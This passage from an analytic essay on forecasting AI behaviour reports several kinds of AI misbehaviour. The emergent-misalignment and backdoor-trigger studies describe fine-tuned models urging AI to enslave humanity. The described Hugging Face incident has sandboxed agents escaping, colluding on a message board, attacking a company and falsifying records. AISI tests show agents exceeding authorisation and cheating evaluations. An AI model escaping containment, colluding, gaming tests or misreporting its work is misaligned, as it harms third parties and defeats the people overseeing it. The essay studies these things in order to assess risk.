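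An attractor can include more than one state. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own latest output and ended up alternating between two versions. In another experiment they cite, the wording of the instructions strongly influenced whether repeated rewriting settled down or kept producing new versions. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) raises a worry about human brains similar to Lorenz's worry about climates with several sets of long-run statistics. It adds that the statistics themselves may shift chaotically, in which case even a probabilistic forecast may fail.

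### Drift during long tasks

Free conversation is a poor model of work, since an agent with a job has a goal that should keep its behavior steady. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. This was still a large advance on older models. A 2024 study cited by Ko and Geiping found significant drift from an assigned personality within eight rounds of conversation between copies of LLaMA-2-70B.

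Backlund and Petersson (2025) measured something closer to the return probability b in *Vending-Bench*, where language models run a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that derailed. A model might misread a delivery schedule, act on the mistake and then turn to irrelevant activity, from which it rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly connected to when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

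Newer models can work on their own for far longer than those did. Their longer runs are evidence that a is lower, but they show little about b, because when an agent seldom goes wrong, testers have few chances to see whether it recovers. The share of time an agent spends outside also depends on how long people let it run, and operators assign longer tasks as agents improve. If a falls to a tenth of its old value while tasks become ten times as long, an agent that doesn't recover is about as likely as before to go wrong by the end of a task.

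### Retraining

The two-state model assumes that a and b stay fixed, but retraining an AI system changes them. In Lorenz's equations, more heating could turn a steady flow into an irregular one. Retraining is more like replacing the equations than increasing the heating, and it can affect behaviour very different from what the developers meant to change.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a narrow set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for code with a reply whose code contained a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice.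 The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a better guide to how far the change had spread.

Training on flawed code wasn't enough by itself to cause misaligned answers. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code produced almost no misaligned answers. In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only if the request contained a certain trigger. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the trigger was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have concluded that the fine-tuning had done no harm.

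Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts asked about the experiment before publication did not expect its result. The researchers reproduced the effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. The effect occurred even in a model with only half a billion weights.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI offered an explanation for why fine-tuning a model on dangerous code can also make it misaligned on unrelated subjects. During its original training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Examples of an assistant that secretly writes dangerous code fit a malicious character better than a helpful one, so fine-tuning on them strengthens the malicious character, which then affects answers on every subject. The researchers found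 an internal signal that matches this account. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

This partly supports premise 3. The pull back can be strong and take little effort, but someone has to notice the problem and apply the correction. The explanation also lets a developer measure the internal signal after each update instead of guessing which questions to ask. But it addresses only one known route from narrow training to broad misbehaviour. Developers who made the next surprising change would again have to find out what to measure.

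### Changed surroundings

An AI system's surroundings can change while its weights stay the same. If the shop gives its refund agent an email account, a year of refund records is still accurate but doesn't cover what the agent will write to suppliers.

Users also adapt, as when customers copy a message that won someone else a refund. If 1 message in 10,000 contains the winning phrase and its use doubles every week, about 10% will contain it after ten weeks. The agent's refunds would rise sharply even though it responded to each message as before, and its earlier refunds would have caused the change. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because their forecasts don't affect the weather. AI Impacts suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive" for a similar reason, because people look for patterns in prices and act on them, which tends to remove the patterns. Adaptation can also help,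 for instance when honest customers learn to include their order number.

When many agents interact, a rare lapse by one can spread to the others. Suppose 1 agent in 5,000 would start an unauthorised channel for talking to other agents. A test with 100 agents has a 98% chance of including no such agent, while a deployment of 20,000 has a 98% chance of including at least one. If the agents can't affect each other, the operator should expect about four to start a channel. If the others join any channel they find, hundreds could end up using one. The method for forecasting rare failures from small tests multiplies the chances that each response is harmless, so it doesn't account for agents influencing each other.

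### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents without many of the safeguards in its products, to measure their full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents nevertheless communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

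OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. An internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

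The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

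#### Which bound failed

An agent might do anything inside its sandbox, but its effects were assumed to stay there. The sandbox was meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, and it failed to do either. The agents needed a service outside the sandbox to install software, and previously unknown flaws in that service gave them a way out.

OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. Its designers had expected that an agent might try to make unauthorised connections and had built controls against this. According to OpenAI, they had not allowed for coordination between separate agents, unknown flaws in supporting software or indirect routes to the network. OpenAI also knew that models sometimes cheat on tests, so it was familiar with this kind of misbehaviour, though not on this scale.

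Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, was also surprised. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she had got wrong beforehand. She had imagined a few separate escapes instead of 700 agents working together, and had thought reports of agents leaving each other notes might be garbled. She had assumed the agents wanted the answers. She hadn't expected them to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to put so much effort into tampering with their own records.

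#### Whether anyone could have forecast it

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. But the first two were not rare in this test. If the tasks were spread evenly, about 2,200 of every 10,000 agents would have had a task that no model had ever solved. OpenAI had also given some agents far more room to reason than its products allow, and the more they reasoned, the more likely they were to join the board.

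Agents had already begun leaving each other notes during training on 12 May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover agents using a message board, and staff decided that the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and rebuilt the service, which erased the board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new board and access to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

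On 7 July, even a persistence baseline would have done better than the assumption that the sandbox would contain the agents. It would have forecast that they would communicate and reach the internet again, because they had just done so. It wouldn't have forecast that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face, but the people responsible for security didn't need that much detail to keep the test switched off. OpenAI says that they hadn't understood what the message board meant.

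Erasing the board failed as a reset because the problem wasn't stored only there. The research model had been in training while the earlier board and internet access existed. OpenAI later found that during one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Monitoring only the overall rate would have missed that rise.

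#### How weak the pull back was

Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. Others objected to particular tactics, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Individual agents had some tendency to stay within bounds, but the board's influence usually outweighed it. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active on the board while the attack was spreading, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it doubted that it had permission, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead.

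These figures come from a record so large that the investigators needed AI to read it. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and caught it making mistakes. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases found involved small experiments. The broad account is well supported because it matches OpenAI's report, but the finer claims about the agents' reasoning are less certain.

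Conditions mattered a lot here too. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, the same kind of misbehaviour could be more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's products. This is reassuring for customers, but it also means that forecasts based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations would have greatly underestimated the danger in OpenAI's own laboratory, where the safeguards were off and the agents ran for days.

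OpenAI has since added barriers, and it now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. In the two-state model, the barriers are meant to lower a and the pause to raise b. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from this attack, so the estimate is a poor guide to how quickly they would detect a different one.

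## Predicting the outcome without the steps

An agent that never recovers from its mistakes will almost certainly go wrong in a long enough run, though nobody can predict at which step. Some influential writers on AI argue that when a very capable system pursues a goal, its individual steps are also hard to predict, but its final result is easy to predict because it keeps choosing steps that lead to the goal.

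### Vinge's principle

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge described a problem writers face when they imagine minds greater than their own. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment, applies it to Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves exactly could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Arbital calls this Vinge's principle. Like Yampolskiy's proof, it covers only a forecaster who predicts every move exactly and has no copy of the program to run.

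According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as we become more confident in a chess program's strength, we become surer that it will win but less sure of its next move.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked what such confidence consists of. He is too weak a chess player to tell Kasparov's play from a lesser grandmaster's, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore lets him predict that the game will probably end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won, but it doesn't help him predict the next move.

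His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict the turn at any junction, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, drives competently and knows the city.

It is easier to predict that a driver will reach their destination than which turns they will take, because a driver who takes a wrong turn notices and corrects it. The same is true of an agent that recovers from its mistakes, since the mistakes don't accumulate.

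### A rating gap of 1,000 points

The online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same argument with a current chess program, Stockfish 17. Its answer to the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* is that we can't predict Stockfish's moves against us but can easily predict that it will win.

Chess ratings put a number on this. In the Elo system, a player who is rated D points above an opponent has

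expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 1,000 points, the expected score is 0.997. The weaker player should take about three points from 1,000 games, for example through six draws. The moves are far less predictable. A spectator with a 40% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves has about a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of guessing 40 in a row.

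Players seldom meet opponents rated 1,000 points below them, so the figure of 0.997 relies mainly on games between closer rivals. When the rating gap is 200 points, the stronger player scores about 3.16 points for every point the weaker one scores. The formula assumes that these ratios multiply, so five such gaps give 3.16⁵, or about 316 to 1. Thousands of past games support the ratio for each 200-point gap, but nobody has a comparable record of contests between people and a machine far smarter than they are.

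The figure also applies only to a normal game. If Stockfish started without its queen and both rooks, we could no longer estimate its chance of winning from its rating. How much a capable system can achieve depends on what it starts with as well as its skill.

Fixed rules help too. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Outside games, we may not know all the rules. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to showing someone in the 11th century the blueprint of an air conditioner, which they might not recognise as a way to cool a room. In such a domain, we can't easily set a low upper limit on what an AI might achieve. OpenAI's sandbox failed partly because the agents used flaws that its designers didn't know about.

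### Surprising moves

In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that when he plays a stronger opponent, each surprising move makes him more confident that he will lose. A commenter pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is just as surprising, but that each surprise from such an opponent would make Yudkowsky more confident that he will win. Surprising moves are therefore evidence that he will lose only if he already has good reason to think the opponent is strong.

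Yudkowsky also imagined a machine that plays chess from his own forecasts. In every position, he states how likely Kasparov is to make each move, and the machine picks a move at random with those probabilities. Even if his forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the machine will play much worse than Kasparov. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a 2% chance to each of many strange moves because he can't tell which are brilliant and which are blunders. Kasparov plays about 1 in 50 of them, but he picks the brilliant ones, while the machine is as likely to pick a blunder. If blunders have a total chance of 2% at each move, the machine will blunder at least once in 55% of 40-move games.

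Someone who simulated an agent using calibrated forecasts of its separate actions could therefore badly underestimate what the real agent can achieve. OpenAI's replay method avoids this particular mistake because the new model itself writes the replies.

The thought experiment also helps with an objection to *Belief in Intelligence*, that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another commenter replied that we can work out where the pinball ends up from the chances at each bounce. But the chances a weaker player would give to each of Kasparov's moves don't give the result of the game. To predict the result, the forecaster also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

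### Knowing the aim

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but according to Yudkowsky in *Vingean reflection*, they could conclude that it was "trying to win" from the way it searched through possible continuations of the game. The developers of a language model can't infer its goal this way, because they wrote neither its search procedure nor its goal and can't be sure which goal it picked up in training.

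According to the online answer about Stockfish, smarter AIs will more predictably reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". The destination is left unspecified, like the unfilled values in Hayek's equations. If Yudkowsky didn't know whether his friend was driving to the airport or to the beach, the friend's skill wouldn't help him guess where they would end up.

An AI system's level of intelligence may not reveal its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an artificial agent's intelligence and final goals are independent of each other. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* defends a narrower version, arguing that people who could build a human-level AI could build one with almost any of a very broad range of goals. Even if that's right, it doesn't settle which of those possible goals training is likely to produce.

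Bostrom nevertheless thought that some features of a superintelligence's behaviour might be predictable without knowledge of its final goal, because many goals call for the same intermediate steps. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* cites his 2014 book for the claim that most goals would give an agent reasons to deceive its operators and resist attempts to change it. For example, an agent that aims to cut refund costs and one that aims to please customers would both usually achieve less if someone switched them off.

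This is a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense, and the Hugging Face incident partly supports it, since agents that were trying to pass a test also falsified records. However, agents don't always do what they have a reason to do, and some of those agents declined to take part. The argument also applies less to short tasks, because an agent whose only goal is to settle today's complaint has little reason to care whether anyone switches it off tomorrow.

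Even when assessors know a system's aim, they may still need to know how it will pursue that aim. If the online shop's agent aims to close complaints and is very good at it, the shop can predict that nearly all complaints will be closed, but the agent might do this by paying everyone or by wearing customers down until they give up. Outcome predictions are useful for chess because only the result counts, whereas the Hugging Face agents caused damage through the steps they took.

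### The dispute about the climate of 2100

These ideas became part of a public argument when MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy on 29 May. MIRI wanted major governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI because it believed misaligned systems smarter than humans would destroy humanity.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, objected in the first comment. He thought several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% without a global pause, whereas he put it below 20%. He complained that they rarely predicted anything new that would happen before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky's defence was that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a "cop-out" because forecasts normally get less accurate the further ahead they go.

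Another commenter answered that this was quite standard, because we can reasonably predict the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months from now. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a particular state. He said it would be fair to compare the climate of 2100 with that of 2040, or the weather in ten days with the weather in three, and he thought the nearer forecast was easier in both cases. Barnett was right about the weather, and Fromm's argument about software agents also confused an average with a particular state.

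His opponent then gave better examples, including the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents. The commenter cited a projection that it will collapse by 2095, with 2050 as the median date, and loosely inferred a 60% chance that it will still exist in 2040 but less than a 5% chance in 2100. If those figures are right, the later state is easier to predict. The best (lowest) possible expected Brier score for an event with probability q is q(1 − q), which is 0.24 for 2040 and less than 0.05 for 2100.

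A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute is a cleaner case:

| Time from now | Chance that the atom has decayed | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 11% | 0.10 |
| 1 minute | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 minutes | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 1 hour | all but about 1 in 10¹⁸ | almost 0 |

The forecasts are of the atom's actual state at each time, not an average, and they are hardest at intermediate times. They eventually get easier because the atom can't return to its earlier state. Similarly, chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction even when the intermediate compounds are too short-lived to observe easily.

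In the discussion of MIRI's post, Barnett accepted that an outcome can sometimes be predicted without the steps. In chemistry, he wrote, we have strong theoretical and empirical reasons to expect a particular equilibrium. But he had seen no comparable argument that advanced AI leads to one end state regardless of how people develop it, let alone one in which everyone is dead.

Extinction is permanent, but that alone doesn't make it likely. If the risk stays at 1% a year, extinction is almost certain in the long run, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. There may also be more than one permanent state. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of extinction and a 3% chance that people make AI safe for good. One of the two will almost certainly happen eventually, but the chance that it is extinction is 25%. To estimate those rates, a forecaster has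 to know quite a lot about what happens along the way.

Barnett also doubted that Stockfish was a good model for AI's effect on the world. The comparison assumes that humanity and AI each act as a single player, that one side's gain is the other's loss, and that the AI wants to win. It also leaves unclear whether winning means killing everyone or just acquiring more resources. These objections don't show that advanced AI would be safe, but they mean that the 0.997 from chess can't be applied to it.

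### What should happen before the end

A commenter who sided partly with Barnett argued that a theory that predicts an outcome usually also predicts something about the events leading to it. Climate projections for 2100 come with projections for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where telescopes will see it before impact, though perhaps not its colour. A theory of AI catastrophe should therefore predict something about the next few years, though it needn't predict everything.

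Someone else offered human flight as a counterexample. Leonardo da Vinci saw birds fly and inferred that people could too, centuries before anyone built a working aeroplane and without knowing what one would look like. Similarly, human brains show that intelligence is physically possible, and nothing suggests that they are the limit. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. But Leonardo's argument supports neither a date nor a probability, so it cannot justify a claim of more than 80% by the end of the century.

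Alex Turner, an AI researcher who comments as TurnTrout, used Bayes' rule to argue that if MIRI has grown more confident because of what it has observed, its theory must already make some testable predictions, since other observations would have made it less confident. Another participant replied that mathematicians learn new things without observing anything. Turner agreed and said he had meant only changes of mind based on empirical evidence.

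Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own detailed forecasts Barnett praised, argued that no theory is unfalsifiable by itself. If the pessimistic theory is untestable before some date, it makes the same predictions as the optimistic one until then, so both are equally untestable. This is correct, but until that date an assessor can compare only each side's starting assumptions.

If the theories predict different events before the final outcome, evidence can accumulate fairly quickly. Moving from a 20% to an 80% chance of catastrophe takes observations that are 16 times as likely under the pessimistic theory as under the alternative, such as four independent ones that are each twice as likely. One participant counted the ease of building helpful language models against MIRI, because its older arguments had suggested this would be hard. The Hugging Face attack, two years later, counts somewhat in MIRI's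 favour, since agents that cheat and hide their tracks are more likely if most goals encourage deception. Neither observation is strong evidence about extinction specifically.

### How far a superintelligence could see

Predicting that a system will reach its goal also assumes that the system is able to reach it. AI Impacts illustrates the limits of skill with three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a smarter player gains nothing. In chess, computers have been better than the best humans for decades. In pinball, the ball's path becomes unpredictable after a few bounces, no matter how intelligent the player is.

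*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that even a mind with unlimited computing power couldn't measure anything with perfect precision, because it would still have to obey the laws of physics. In a chaotic system, even uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until it affects events that people can see, so better reasoning improves predictions less and less.

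AI Impacts applies this to a familiar story in which an AI confined to a computer says something to its operator. The remark slightly changes the operator's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a long chain of consequences that ends with factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because at some point it would pass through a chaotic system. The human brain may be such a system, and chaotic activity in neurons typically becomes unpredictable in less than a second. AI Impacts therefore doubts that an AI could find the perfect manipulative message by simulating its reader.

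AI Impacts also discusses a claim by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. This is weak evidence about machines, because leaders may also need charm, and people may have chosen them for it. AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligence's advantage might be smaller than we expect, but not that it would be close to zero.

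Commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that an intelligent agent does more than predict. Skilled pinball players, for example, keep the ball where they can control it and avoid the chaotic parts of the table. Many human manipulators are effective without simulating anyone's brain.

An agent needs much less foresight if it can make frequent corrections. Suppose the uncertainty in a ball's position starts at 1 millimetre and doubles at every bounce, reaching about a metre after ten bounces. A player who can measure the ball to within a millimetre and nudge it accurately after each bounce has to predict only one bounce ahead, and can keep the error to about 2 millimetres throughout the game.

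So chaos rules out the plan that starts with one remark and then runs by itself, but a plan that the AI adjusts as events unfold remains possible if the AI has continued access. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to change what they do every day as new uncertainties grew. One commenter suggested that a person under an AI's influence might recover during a stay in the countryside, away from its messages. An operator who cuts an AI's connections halfway through a plan would likewise stop it from making corrections, unless it had already left behind a copy or a human helper to make them.

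## What an assessment of an AI system can claim

Before operators give an AI system access to anything valuable, they have to decide whether it is safe enough. According to premise 4, knowing its likely outputs and output range is enough for this decision. Whether that's true depends on how precisely the assessor states them and on how much damage the system could do.

### A claim someone can check

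Suppose the developer of the online shop's refund agent reports, "We tested the agent thoroughly, and it very rarely refuses a valid claim." Nobody could disprove this, because "very rarely" might mean 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. The developer also doesn't say which version of the agent, which customers or which months the statement covers.

Now suppose the developer picked 3,000 valid claims at random from September's records, and the agent wrongly refused 45 of them, or 1.5%. The developer could then write:

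> There is a 95% probability that version 3.2 of the agent will wrongly refuse between 6 and 24 of the first 1,000 valid claims from UK customers in November. This forecast applies to the agent with its present instructions, read-only access to orders and a payment tool limited to £200. Two staff members will judge which refusals were wrong. A wrong refusal costs the customer about £40, and staff can reverse it. The forecast lapses if the shop changes the model, its instructions or its tools, or if more than a tenth of the claims concern products that the shop didn't sell in September.

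The shop can check this claim in November. It specifies the behaviour, the system and its tools, the customers, the period and volume, the probability, the severity, and the changes that would void it.

The range of 6 to 24 wrong refusals allows for chance in the next 1,000 claims as well as uncertainty about the underlying rate, which the 3,000 test cases put between about 1.1% and 1.9%. A developer who allowed only for uncertainty about the rate would forecast 11 to 19 wrong refusals. The actual number would fall outside that range about three times in ten, even if nothing about the agent or its customers had changed.

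The shop should be able to verify the conditions that void the claim without looking at the refusals, so that the developer can't use those conditions to excuse a bad month. The claim should also list the model's tools, because the same model with an email account can do harm that wouldn't appear in refund records.

### Rate, scale and severity

To judge whether a system is acceptable, an assessor needs to know its error rate, how often people will use it, and how much harm each error does. A fault in 1 of every 10,000 replies occurs 100,000 times in a billion replies, which a popular model may produce in a day. If the fault is a badly formatted table that takes ten seconds to fix, users lose a thousandth of a second per reply on average. If it is a dangerous medical instruction that seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of the people who receive it, it harms 100 people a day at that volume.

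A rare fault can matter more than a common one even for the shop. Suppose the agent saves £2 of staff time per claim. Wrong refusals cost £0.60 per claim (1.5% of £40), so the agent is worth using. But if each claim also carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that the agent leaks the whole customer database, which would cost £500,000, leaks cost an average of £5 per claim. In that case the shop should not use the agent, even though leaks are 1,500 times rarer than wrong refusals.

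To justify using the agent, the shop would have to show that the chance of a leak is below about 1 in 360,000. By the rule of three, this would take more than a million trials without a leak. Letting the agent see only the order in question would be much easier, and a leak could then expose only one customer.

Premise 4 therefore holds for the wrong refusals, where a few thousand test cases give a useful estimate. For the leak, a test of that size gives almost no useful information about the probability, so the shop needs a narrow limit on the agent's effects. The cost comparison also assumes that the shop can put a price on the harm, and few people would accept that saving £2 per claim could make up for a death.

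### What the result for GPT-6 Astra supports

In September 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). They gave three OpenAI models difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. In the scenarios, earlier attempts had failed and the internet connection seemed to be on by accident. The researchers measured how often a model attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise, a rate that is easy to misread. They had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

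Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer of the scenarios.

The result shows that Astra without its filters sometimes makes such attacks in situations like these, and it did so more often than Sol. This is reason enough not to run similar exercises on a machine with a real internet connection.

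It doesn't show that Astra attacks someone in 29.2% of its uses. For situations like the ones in the test, the chance of an attack per task in real use is roughly

(share of tasks that resemble the test) × (attack rate in such tasks) × (share of attacks that the safeguards miss)

AISI estimated only the middle factor, 29.2%, which is consistent with very different forecasts. If one task in a million resembles the test and the safeguards miss 1% of attacks, about 3 attacks will get through per billion tasks. If one task in 1,000 resembles the test and the safeguards miss half of attacks, about 150,000 will get through per billion tasks, which is 50,000 times as many.

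Even the middle factor is not accurate to the decimal place given. The researchers told a language model what kinds of situation tend to produce the behaviour, had it write 100 scenarios, and ran each scenario five times. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way if all 500 runs were independent, and about 9 points if the five runs of each scenario always ended alike, since there would then be only 100 independent results. In either case, the gap between Astra and Sol is too large to be sampling error.

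Small changes in the instructions affected the attack rate far more than sampling error did. The standard instructions listed the networks that were in bounds, and the internet was not among them. With these instructions, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs of the ten scenarios that had most often led it to attack in early testing. When the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of bounds, it attacked in 4 of 49. Readers who combine Help Net Security's headline with the 29.2% could get the wrong impression, because the explicit ban applied only in the 49 runs with the added sentence.

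In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. No human answered "no", so the rate for an agent with an attentive supervisor may be quite different.

Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead, so it might attack less often when it believes the targets are real. But some runs ended before the model had finished trying, which would make the measured rate too low.

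Such behaviour also occurs outside simulations. In an earlier test, AISI ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions in those runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. Mythos 5 again had the highest rate in the simulations described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which suggests that such simulations can identify the model that most often behaves this way outside them.

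#### When the ranking reverses

OpenAI reported the opposite ranking from its own tests, in which Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, gives figures from one of OpenAI's simulations. Across 54,218 tasks, the graders flagged 34 of Astra's actions as fairly serious or worse, compared with 73 of Sol's.

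Both results can be right, because Astra may be safer than Sol in ordinary work but more dangerous in a difficult security exercise with no obvious solution. OpenAI's figures are more relevant to a company that wants help with its spreadsheets, and AISI's to one that wants to test its defences. An unqualified claim that either model is safer would mislead one of these companies.

### Assessments that go out of date

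Even a well-worded claim can quickly become useless. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

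Twelve successes out of twelve put the success rate above about 78% with 95% confidence, but only under the test's conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models ran without their safeguards, that no human defenders responded to the attack, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but advised businesses to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Such an analysis may have been correct when it was written, but attackers have changed since then.

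Better tests before release would help only partly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating in its tests had tried to cheat. A model that finds the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test may appear more capable than it is. Testers can't correct the scores just by asking the models whether they cheated, because the models didn't reliably admit it.

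### Safety cases

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, assessors use safety cases to combine many separate claims into one decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

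The shop's safety case might start with the claim that its agent can lose at most £10,000 a day through refunds. This follows from three smaller claims: the payment software rejects refunds above £200, it allows only 50 a day, and the agent can't change the software. The shop would provide evidence for each one, such as test results or a record of the agent's permissions. A critic can look for the weakest step, for instance by trying to change the software's settings from the agent's account.

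If the conclusion depends on every step being true, small doubts add up. A case with ten independent steps, each 99% certain, is only about 90% certain overall.

One kind of safety case argues that a system isn't capable of causing the harm. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. After Zero Energy, OpenAI could hardly use this argument for GPT-6 Astra. Sol's failures on the same network would give some support to the argument for Sol, but AISI noted that better software around a model, a bigger budget or human help could improve its results. Developers of the most capable models therefore have to argue that the model won't use its abilities harmfully, or that barriers will stop it.

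In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed doing this work earlier. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any run that trains one of the most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of capability.

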